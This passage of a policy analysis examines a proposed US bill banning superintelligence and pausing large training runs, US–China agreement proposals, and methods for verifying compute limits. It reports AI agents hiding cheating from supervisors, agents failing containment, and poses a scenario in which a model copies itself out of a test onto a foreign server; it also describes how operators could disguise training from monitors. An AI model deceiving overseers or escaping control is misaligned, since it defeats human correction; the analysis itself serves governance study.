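Another problem is what counts as one system. A model that performs modestly alone may do much better once a developer gives it tools, a long memory and instructions for checking its work. The phrase about easily modified systems would have let a regulator judge the model by what it could do with those additions. Without it, a developer could argue that the bare model is legal and that whoever adds the tools is responsible for the result. The bill's effect on a group of agents, such as those that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in July, would also depend on whether the law treated the group as a single system.

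### The capabilities banned before superintelligence

The bill also covers what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Casar adds systems that try to escape human oversight and "AI building AI", meaning recursive self-improvement.

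This list may affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because some existing systems already show these characteristics. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents in July tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their human supervisors had asked. That would ordinarily count as deceiving humans.

Read literally, a "capacity" to deceive would cover almost any chatbot, since a model that can write a con artist's lines for a novel can also write them for a real con artist. It would also cover the small models that safety researchers deliberately train to deceive so they can study how to detect deception. Weapons design raises a similar question of degree. A model that explains reaction rates to a chemistry student gives some help to a would-be weapon maker, but so does a textbook. The bill's term "uplift" usually means help beyond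 what a person could get from such ordinary sources, and a workable rule would have to specify how much additional help is too much.

Whether the ban on AI building AI applies depends on how much of the work people still do. Casar described the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, with people choosing the goals. If that is legal, the line falls somewhere between having an engineer approve each change and having one approve only the finished model. A company could move from the first practice to the second by gradually reducing the number of people who check the work, without any single step looking like a violation.

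Accounts of the bill differ on what happens to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, whereas Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' release, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company would normally have to fix the model rather than destroy it. Casar's assurance that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" also fits this reading. But nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a capability such as deception from a large model while keeping the rest, so a company ordered to do so might in practice have to withdraw the model.

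### The pause above 10^25 operations

Stan reports that, for the pause, the bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations. The sponsors' first summary referred to "advanced AI" without giving a threshold.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. These are about 2 and 50 times the bill's limit of 10^25. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above that limit. The bill would therefore stop any company from training a new model with as much computation as GPT-4, which is more than three years old.

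The training run would not be especially expensive either. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which many companies could afford but most universities could not.

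Developers have also learned to get more out of each operation. A common estimate of the compute used in training is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's limit, so an American company could have built V3 during the pause. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, which were stronger than the original GPT-4.

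The limit is therefore a poor measure of danger. It would block an unremarkable model trained inefficiently but allow a better one trained with less compute. A developer could also use its existing large model to generate training data for a new one below the limit. Supporters could reply that this is a reason to set the limit low, because each year's improvements make models trained with a given amount of compute more capable. Regulators can also check compute before a model is trained, but they can test its capabilities only afterwards. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but it presumes that models above that threshold pose systemic risk and imposes extra duties on their developers without halting development.

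The table applies the bill's definitions to some awkward cases. Its judgements are inferences from the published wording, and a court or the new department might decide differently.

| System | Superintelligence under the 3 September summary? | Superintelligence under the introduced bill? | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that beats every grandmaster | No, because it covers one domain | No | None |
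| A new chatbot of GPT-4's size and ability | Probably not | No | The pause |
| The strongest agents of late 2026 | Arguably yes | Probably not | Successors fall under the pause; the agents may have banned capabilities |
| A small biology model that can design a pandemic virus but cannot act on its own | Probably not, because it cannot execute a plan | Probably not, for the same reason | The ban on help with weapons design |
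| A thousand cooperating copies of a model trained below 10^25 | Depends on whether they count as one system | Depends on the same question | Possibly none |

The case in the last row is the most worrying for the bill's supporters, because the copies could work continuously and share what they learned. If no single copy showed a banned capability, the department might have no reason to examine them.

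The pause's effect on products that people already use is less clear. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the models behind the most popular chatbots are above the limit, and companies keep training them after release to fix errors and close security holes. Counting that training as development would make it unlawful for a company to repair its own product during the pause, while exempting it would let a company call a major upgrade a repair.

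According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had set clear rules. Government departments are seldom fully staffed, and this one would start with no employees. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies and their employees. The Senate would also have to confirm the new department's leaders, and federal agencies often take more than a year to complete a major rule. The pause therefore seems unlikely to last less than a year.

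The condition would also let Congress prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a President could do so by not nominating anyone to run it. An administration that disliked the law would have to build the new regulator before companies could resume work, so the AI industry would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded department.

### The department and the penalties

After the pause ended, a company would need a federal charter before it could build any advanced model. Scripps News reports that the company would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities to keep the charter. It would also have to submit a plan to the department before developing each model, let officials examine the model during training, and get final approval before releasing it to the public. After release, according to Tom's Guide, the department could order the company to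 disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

A board of outside scientists would advise the department. Its value would depend on whom the government appointed, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that build them.

Casar defends this system by arguing that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". New drugs and aircraft designs do need federal approval before sale, but most dietary supplements do not. His comparison is stronger for products that can kill many people at once. It would be stronger still if regulators could test an AI model as thoroughly as an aircraft. Drug companies have to show in established kinds of trials that their products are safe and effective, but no accepted trial would show that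 a model will never deceive its operators.

The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, so a company could not avoid the ban by buying a system from abroad. In the September summary, the prison term of up to 20 years applied to any "persons". The introduced bill seems narrower. Tom's Guide describes it as covering "certain company decisionmakers" and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. An engineer who followed a manager's instructions might not face prison, although the manager could.

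In law, a person usually acts recklessly by knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Prosecutors would have to show something like a warning from the company's own tests followed by a decision to continue, but not that an executive meant to build a superintelligence. This standard suits a technology whose developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do, because it protects a company that was careful but surprised. However, it might discourage a company from testing for results it does not want to know about, unless the department required the tests.

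Sanders and Casar call the 20-year term similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because the federal law against making an atomic weapon without permission has carried a minimum sentence of 25 years since 2004.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. American companies normally get their corporate charters from a state such as Delaware, so it would be unusual for federal officials to cancel one, but they could revoke the federal AI charter. According to accounts of the introduced bill, a company would lose that charter, forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved, and surrender its technology to the government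 for destruction. This would probably end the business of OpenAI or Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Google would lose a major division but could continue to sell advertising.

### The international clause

The sponsors' summary covers the international part of the bill in one sentence. The bill would make it US policy "to pursue international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" so that nobody develops superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The summary of 3 September and the release of 23 September use the same wording.

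Roll Call reports that the Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to cooperate with the State Department in seeking agreements to ban superintelligence. The new department would not yet exist when the bill became law, and it would have to write the domestic rules before companies could return to work. The State Department could open talks without it, but would then be negotiating limits on a technology before the government had decided how to measure that technology.

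The sponsors' summaries and Roll Call's account do not mention a deadline for starting talks, a country to start them with, a way to check that other governments comply, or a consequence if talks fail. China is the obvious partner because it is the main US rival in AI, but a President could cite a joint declaration with the United Kingdom and Japan as an effort to carry out the policy.

The clause requires the government only to pursue an agreement, not to reach one. The agreement could take any form, not just a treaty, and officials might also count a non-binding pledge. The sponsors' release of 3 September said the bill would "direct" the United States to pursue agreements, but in legal effect the clause is much closer to a statement of policy.

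The clause would still have some use. A later President who wanted a worldwide ban could cite a law in which Congress had endorsed the goal, and officials in two departments would be responsible for working on it. Congress could strengthen the clause by requiring a report every six months on which governments the State Department had approached and how they had replied.

The bill would impose both the pause and the ban in the United States even without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged on 23 September that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. If talks failed, the government would be left with export controls and cooperation with allies, which could make it slower and more expensive for another country to build superintelligence. But export controls cannot prohibit a government from building it with its own chips,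 and the American ban would remain in force if one did.

The bill would also ban superintelligence and pause training above 10^25 operations in the US, while the clause seeks only to prevent superintelligence abroad. Even if China agreed to everything in the clause on the day the bill became law, Chinese companies could still train models using 50 times as many operations as the American limit, as long as the models were not superintelligent. American companies would have to wait for the new department before training above the limit.

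### Sanders's call for a treaty with China

Sanders has asked for more than his bill would require. Scripps News reported that on the call with reporters on 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty pausing the development of advanced AI. Roll Call reported that the limits he wanted Trump to discuss with Xi included a ban on superintelligence. A treaty with both the pause and the ban would close the gap in the bill, because Chinese developers would have to stop at the same time as American ones. China would also have to accept the treaty's definition of the pause. Persuading it to accept a limit of 10^25 operations would be hard, because its companies are trying to catch up.

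The bill does not require Trump to seek such a treaty, so Sanders cited a Republican example. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev". He was probably thinking of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

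The example of Reagan and Gorbachev fits a pause better than a ban on superintelligence. They were giving up missiles that both sides had built and could count. The United States and China similarly both have companies able to train models above a given size, but nobody has a superintelligence. Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it came into general use, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, but they could describe a blinding laser precisely. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on a description of superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar changed their own between 3 and 23 September.

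## Proposals for an agreement between the United States and China

Several members of Congress want an agreement with China that would not depend on a definition of superintelligence. Liccardo and Kiley's bill would have the US government negotiate over how to test the strongest models, report accidents and check that each side complies. Seventeen senators and several House Democrats made related requests in letters to the administration. Most of these proposals would let companies in both countries keep building larger models, although the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

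### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Liccardo, a Democrat, represents part of Silicon Valley. Kiley won his seat as a Republican and now sits as an independent. On 22 September Liccardo's office announced, in a release distributed by Targeted News Service, that the two "will introduce" their bill that day. IANS reported the proposal a day later without giving a bill number, so it is unclear whether the two congressmen formally filed it.

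One part of the bill would make it easier for American AI safety experts to talk to their Chinese counterparts. The other would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards on model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification. For example, if both governments used the same test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, officials in Washington could interpret a Chinese company's result, and auditors could confirm that the company had run the test.

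Liccardo was already working on similar domestic measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that he thought both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. But federal law does not yet require American companies to let outside auditors examine their models, so American negotiators would be asking Chinese companies to accept audits that American companies could refuse.

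Liccardo argues that technical work has to start before political leaders can usefully meet. Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. New data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the governments could not agree on inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The experts' work helped to show which limits the two sides could check.

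The talks would focus on loss of human control, models that do not pursue their intended purposes, major cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. IANS does not list military AI among the subjects. Leaving it out would make it easier to argue that the resulting agreement did not limit arms, and so did not need Congress's approval under the 1961 arms control act. It would also exclude the uses of AI that each government may fear most from the other.

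The bill would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. CAISI would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing and verification. The sum is large for this body, since Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024. The October guidance described in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) came partly from a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

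Under the Case-Zablocki Act, Congress normally learns of an agreement only after the government has concluded it. Here, the State and Commerce Departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month, while members could still object to the terms. But if an update named the lowest compute limit the administration would accept and then leaked, Chinese officials would have no reason to offer more.

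IANS mentions no clause giving Congress's advance approval to any resulting agreement, so the administration would have to seek approval afterwards or rely on the President's own powers.

### Protection against distillation

The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to pursue protections for American intellectual property against distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of its development cost. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

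Distillation is partly a safety problem, because the new model may acquire the original's abilities without its refusals of harmful requests. But American companies would gain far more than Chinese ones from a rule against it, at least while they have the stronger models. China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips. A clause against distillation could therefore make the negotiation harder, even though it helps the bill in Congress by showing that its sponsors take Chinese copying seriously.

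### The legal barriers to expert talks

IANS reports that the bill would remove legal barriers to "narrowly defined" discussions between American and Chinese experts, but the report does not name the barriers. The best known is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China, unless Congress specifically authorises the activity or the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity meets certain security conditions. The amendment does not name the State or Commerce Departments, and it does not apply to private companies that use their own money. It could keep White House science advisers out of the talks, but it probably would not stop CAISI's staff or a researcher at Anthropic from taking part.

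Export controls are a more likely obstacle for company researchers. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a person can export technology by describing it, so an engineer may need a licence to explain controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague in a meeting. The rules do not cover information that is already public, or most results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. Two researchers could therefore discuss a published method for detecting deception, but discussing unpublished details of how a company trained its strongest model would be riskier.

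The Chinese colleague's employer also matters. In 2025 the Commerce Department added the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to send listed organisations anything the export rules cover, even items they could send to another Chinese recipient without one. The Beijing academy has hosted international meetings on AI safety, so its staff would be obvious people to invite.

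These rules became harder to interpret in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Six days later, Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked the department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations. They were concerned that the decision could set a precedent for regulating frontier AI. A lawyer advising an Anthropic researcher before a meeting in Beijing would want to know whether the controls covered technical information about the models as well as the models themselves.

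A wilful breach of the export rules can be punished with up to 20 years in prison, so companies have reason to avoid even conversations that are probably legal. Other laws are less likely to be an obstacle. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, but prosecutors have never won a conviction under it. Antitrust law could matter if rival companies used the meetings to agree to hold back a product.

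Liccardo and Kiley would remove some of this uncertainty by barring participants from sharing proprietary intellectual property, information that would help with distillation, or sensitive cybersecurity and national security information. Participants could still compare definitions of a serious incident, ways of isolating a test environment, and procedures for shutting down a model.

Joint testing would be much harder to fit within these limits. Suppose a Chinese scientist wanted to check an American company's claim that its model refuses to help design a pathogen. The scientist would have to ask the model thousands of questions, and the answers could be used as training data for distillation. The questions could also be sensitive, because a good test of knowledge about biological weapons shows which steps are difficult. The experts might have to agree on a method and then let each country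 test its own models, so each side would have to trust the other to report the results honestly.

### The senators' letter

Senator Chris Van Hollen, Democrat of Maryland, led the letter of 23 September, and the 16 other signatories included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. The senators wanted Trump to raise AI directly with Xi instead of leaving it to lower-level officials. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they wrote that international cooperation would have to involve "many countries" but should start with China.

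The senators asked for a formal agreement on standards for developing and testing models, on monitoring, and on human control of autonomous systems. They also wanted "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed. IANS reports that they cited the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the two countries could verify despite their hostility. The senators did not choose a method of verification or say whether the agreement should be a treaty.

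Unlike Liccardo and Kiley, the senators made military AI one of their main subjects. They noted that both countries were integrating AI into autonomous and unmanned systems, and asked that people keep meaningful control over the use of military AI. A binding rule on this would be closer to an arms limit than anything in the Liccardo–Kiley bill is.

The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. IANS describes this as part of an effort to prevent people from using AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harmful purposes. A pause would prevent new models from giving attackers more help, but people could still misuse the models already released. IANS gives no threshold, length or starting date for the pause.

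The senators considered existing safeguards inadequate in both countries. The United States relied on voluntary testing before release. China reportedly had testing and registration requirements for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied them. They argued that Congress should keep working on domestic safeguards during the talks, whereas opponents of regulation often say that the United States should not restrict its own companies until China agrees to do the same.

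### The House letters

On 18 September, 29 House members, including the California Democrats Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, wrote to Rubio and Bessent, the officials who would run a dialogue with China on AI safety. They asked for these talks to continue beyond one summit. This was a smaller request than the senators' because a dialogue commits neither government to a result. But if the same American and Chinese officials met several times a year, they would at least know whom to call in an emergency.

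Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Trump to lead "a coordinated international effort" towards a global framework, as Gold reported on 14 September. Her approach would bring in countries that have few frontier AI companies but many data centers, and countries whose citizens would suffer from an accident elsewhere. It would also be slower, because dozens of governments would have to agree, and such frameworks tend to end up with the terms the most reluctant governments will accept.

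Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, wrote on 23 September to ask Trump and Xi for common rules to protect workers, consumers and security, according to IANS. Governments already regulate jobs and consumer products in their own ways, and the case for matching China's rules is weaker there than for pathogens or loss of control, where an accident could cross borders.

### Proposals from October to December

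On 7 October Cantwell published a six-point framework for governing AI, a policy proposal with no bill text. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, she wants a secure channel with Beijing, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, for emergencies such as a major malfunction or loss of control over an autonomous system. She also wants independent audits before release, and tests to ensure that a system cannot modify itself to get around its safety controls.

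Cantwell would work with allies to develop common standards, share information about incidents, and coordinate export controls to keep the most advanced American AI from adversaries. Her framework would make China both a party to the emergency channel and a target of the export controls. These roles are compatible in principle, since the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline while each tried to deny the other its military technology. But Chinese officials could well offer less on safety while the United States is tightening the controls.

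Her proposal came about two weeks after Washington and Beijing announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. IANS does not explain how her proposal would differ, but the proposal could improve on the September channel by listing the incidents each side must report.

In November, Jacobs turned to domestic legislation, publishing an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs' office, says the bill would require AI companies to report incidents and would give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The release does not mention an agreement with China.

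Much of the attention to China in November went to chips instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened a bipartisan campaign for tighter controls. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would rule out a concession American negotiators might have offered in exchange for inspections or a pause.

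### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Partner | Main subjects | Legal force | Pause | Verification | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liccardo–Kiley bill | China | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, distillation | None unless enacted; seeks binding safeguards | None reported | A subject of the talks | State and Commerce Departments, CAISI |
| Van Hollen letter | China first, then other countries | Development and testing standards, military AI | None; seeks a formal agreement | Asks Trump to consider a mutual one | Technical means, unspecified | Trump, directly with Xi |
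| Jacobs–Bera letter | China | AI safety risks, including misuse | None; seeks a dialogue | None reported | None reported | Rubio and Bessent |
| Ansari letter | Many countries | A global framework for AI | None; form of agreement unclear | None reported | None reported | Trump |
| McDonald Rivet letter | China | Workers, consumers, security | None; seeks common rules | None reported | None reported | Trump and Xi |
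| Cantwell framework | China for emergencies, allies for standards | Serious incidents, catastrophic risks | None without further action | None reported | Audits and testing of American models | Congress and the administration |

Sanders's call for a treaty pausing advanced AI goes further than any of these.

### If a model copied itself out of a test

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to a rented server in another country and starts running there. The company discovers this two days later.

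The US government would first have to learn of the escape, and no proposal for talks with China would by itself require the company to report it. On 16 October federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as limiting an agent's access to networks and tools, but all ten are voluntary, according to Lau and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a House bill from July, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. An unreleased model that escaped from a test would probably be excluded on both grounds. The SAFE AI Act might cover such a case, depending on how its sponsors define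 an incident.

If the company did tell the government, Liccardo and Kiley's hotline would give officials a way to warn Beijing. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Under the bill, neither the United States nor China would have to warn the other unless American officials negotiated a comparable promise.

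If the warning included the server's address, China could help to find and shut down the copy, but Chinese intelligence would also learn where to find one of America's most valuable models. American officials might prefer to contact the country that hosts the server, get the copy shut down, and tell Beijing afterwards. An agreement would have to specify how soon each side must give notice and how much it must disclose, or each government would choose the timing that suited it.

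If the company were Chinese, Washington would depend on Beijing's willingness to call. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to its authorities within hours, but that rule does not oblige the authorities to tell anyone abroad. Chinese officials would have a strong reason to call if the copy were running on an American cloud service and they needed help to stop it. If it stayed inside China, they could keep quiet, and the United States might never learn of it. Hotlines also fail when one side does not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

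Trump could follow the senators' advice and raise the escape with Xi. Human control is one of the subjects they listed, so an agreement on their terms might require both countries to monitor models closely during tests. The senators did not propose a pause after an escape, but an agreement could require one, for example by making the company whose model escaped stop training similar models until it found the cause.

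The dialogue that Jacobs and Bera requested would give American officials someone to consult, but it would not require either side to disclose anything. The common rules that McDonald Rivet requested might cover the escape under "security", but her request, as IANS describes it, is too general to tell.

Ansari's global framework would help most with the server, because a US–China agreement might not oblige the country hosting it to act. American AI has already caused trouble abroad. Lau and colleagues report that on 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website. A US–China agreement would not by itself entitle Australia to a warning.

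Cantwell's emergency channel comes closest to covering this case, because she included loss of control over an autonomous system. But the incident would have to threaten one country's security. The American government might decide that a copy it had already switched off was not a threat, while Chinese officials might still want to know how the model had escaped.

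## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

The members of Congress who want a verifiable agreement with China have left negotiators to choose the method of verification. Which methods would work depends on what an agreement limits. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers. With more effort, they can tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. It would be much harder for them to determine what a finished model can do, or whether a small team of researchers has found a cheaper way to train the next one.

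Most published schemes start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors that few factories can make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight schemes and divided the work into tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips, and monitoring how known chips are used. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls.

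### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three firms make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could log each chip and track it to a declared data center. China's chip industry is growing, so an agreement would also have to put inspectors in Chinese factories.

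A registry started today would miss chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace most of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Some of these are probably in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

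No international registry of AI chips exists, but governments could start one with the sales records of chipmakers and server makers. They could also require every owner of a large cluster to report it. Honest owners would comply, so the registry would mainly help by showing which chips nobody had reported.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Reaching that limit would take about 289,000 chip-days on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. A government that wanted to cheat could use 10,000 chips for about 29 days or 1,000 chips for about 289 days.

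The table extends the calculation to other limits. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what such sites look like from outside.

| Chips | Power draw | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | Nothing unusual; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
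| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | A large cooling plant beside a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | A site that is very hard to hide |

Satellites can already find the larger sites without the other country's permission. In one test, software that recognises data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that satellites might miss even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner concealed it.

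Inspectors can use electricity records to help find sites to inspect, because a data center draws a steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills do too, and a 100-kilowatt site would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. Foreign inspectors would also need the cooperation of local utilities, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

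A government in a hurry would therefore need a building that satellites can probably find. With 1,000 chips, it could use an ordinary-looking building, but it would have to keep the run secret for more than nine months, despite staff turnover and the need to replace broken chips. If inspectors took six weeks to get permission for a visit, they would arrive after a run on 10,000 chips had finished, but months before a run on 1,000 chips ended.

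Splitting the work among sites would let a violator train a model quickly and in secret. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each could finish in 29 days if they could train one model together over ordinary internet connections. This is hard because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models across continents, but these had at most 10 billion parameters and were small compared with the leading models. It warns that if these methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs.

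*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centers. Tracking would also help with training split across several sites, since inspectors could notice that a registered chip is missing from its declared site even if nobody finds where it went.

### Watching a known data center

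An inspector inside a building can see that it is a data center and can count the chips. Governments could send inspectors now, although they would have to recruit people with the right skills. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests cameras to show whether anyone removes or tampers with the chips, and visits during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms. An inspector could not learn from any of this what a chip is calculating.

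A power meter might show whether a data center is training an AI model. When many chips train one model, they all compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips answering users' questions have no steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator does not control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples.

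They then tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, disguising the training also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A government that had hidden just enough chips for a forbidden run might then have only about half as many as it needed, or fewer.

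The results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real data center with thousands of chips. Other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so testing 1,000 sites every day would produce about one false alarm a day to investigate. The meter also cannot find undeclared data centers.

Inspectors could ask the operator to declare what each group of chips was doing, then repeat part of the work to see whether the results matched. This would catch a company that described a large training run as a small one. It would also give inspectors access to the company's code and data.

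Checks built into the chips would reduce the need for people on site. A chip could report its location, keep a record of its work, or stop working unless an outside authority renewed its licence. Existing chips were not designed for this, and an owner could refuse to install new software. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that a competent government could not secretly defeat, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues still considered two to five years the best estimate at the end of 2025. Until such mechanisms are ready, they say, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips, or operators would have to switch them off.

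Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI systems cannot defeat. This concern is more than theoretical, because OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train now would take about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years.

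On 1,000 chips, the training time for that model would fall from 289 days now to 96 in one year, 32 in two and 11 in three. To finish in 29 days, a government would need 10,000 chips now, about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. The site needed would therefore shrink from one that is recognisable in satellite images to one that satellite monitoring has missed in tests. After three years, 100 chips in a shipping container could train the model in about 107 days.

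If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could legally stay just below a limit of 10^25 operations and, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that would take 2.7 × 10^26 operations today. To keep the same limit on capability, an agreement would have to cut its computation limit by two-thirds every year. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules and make hidden sites harder to find.

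Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. Nobody could have adjusted a treaty limit in advance for such a discovery.

A higher limit is easier to enforce. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, a cheat with 100,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach the limit, and other governments would probably find a site that large. But that limit would allow models well beyond those of 2025. The four complete agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 operations, so even people who want a ban disagree about the limit by up to a factor of a thousand.

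### Research, people and finished models

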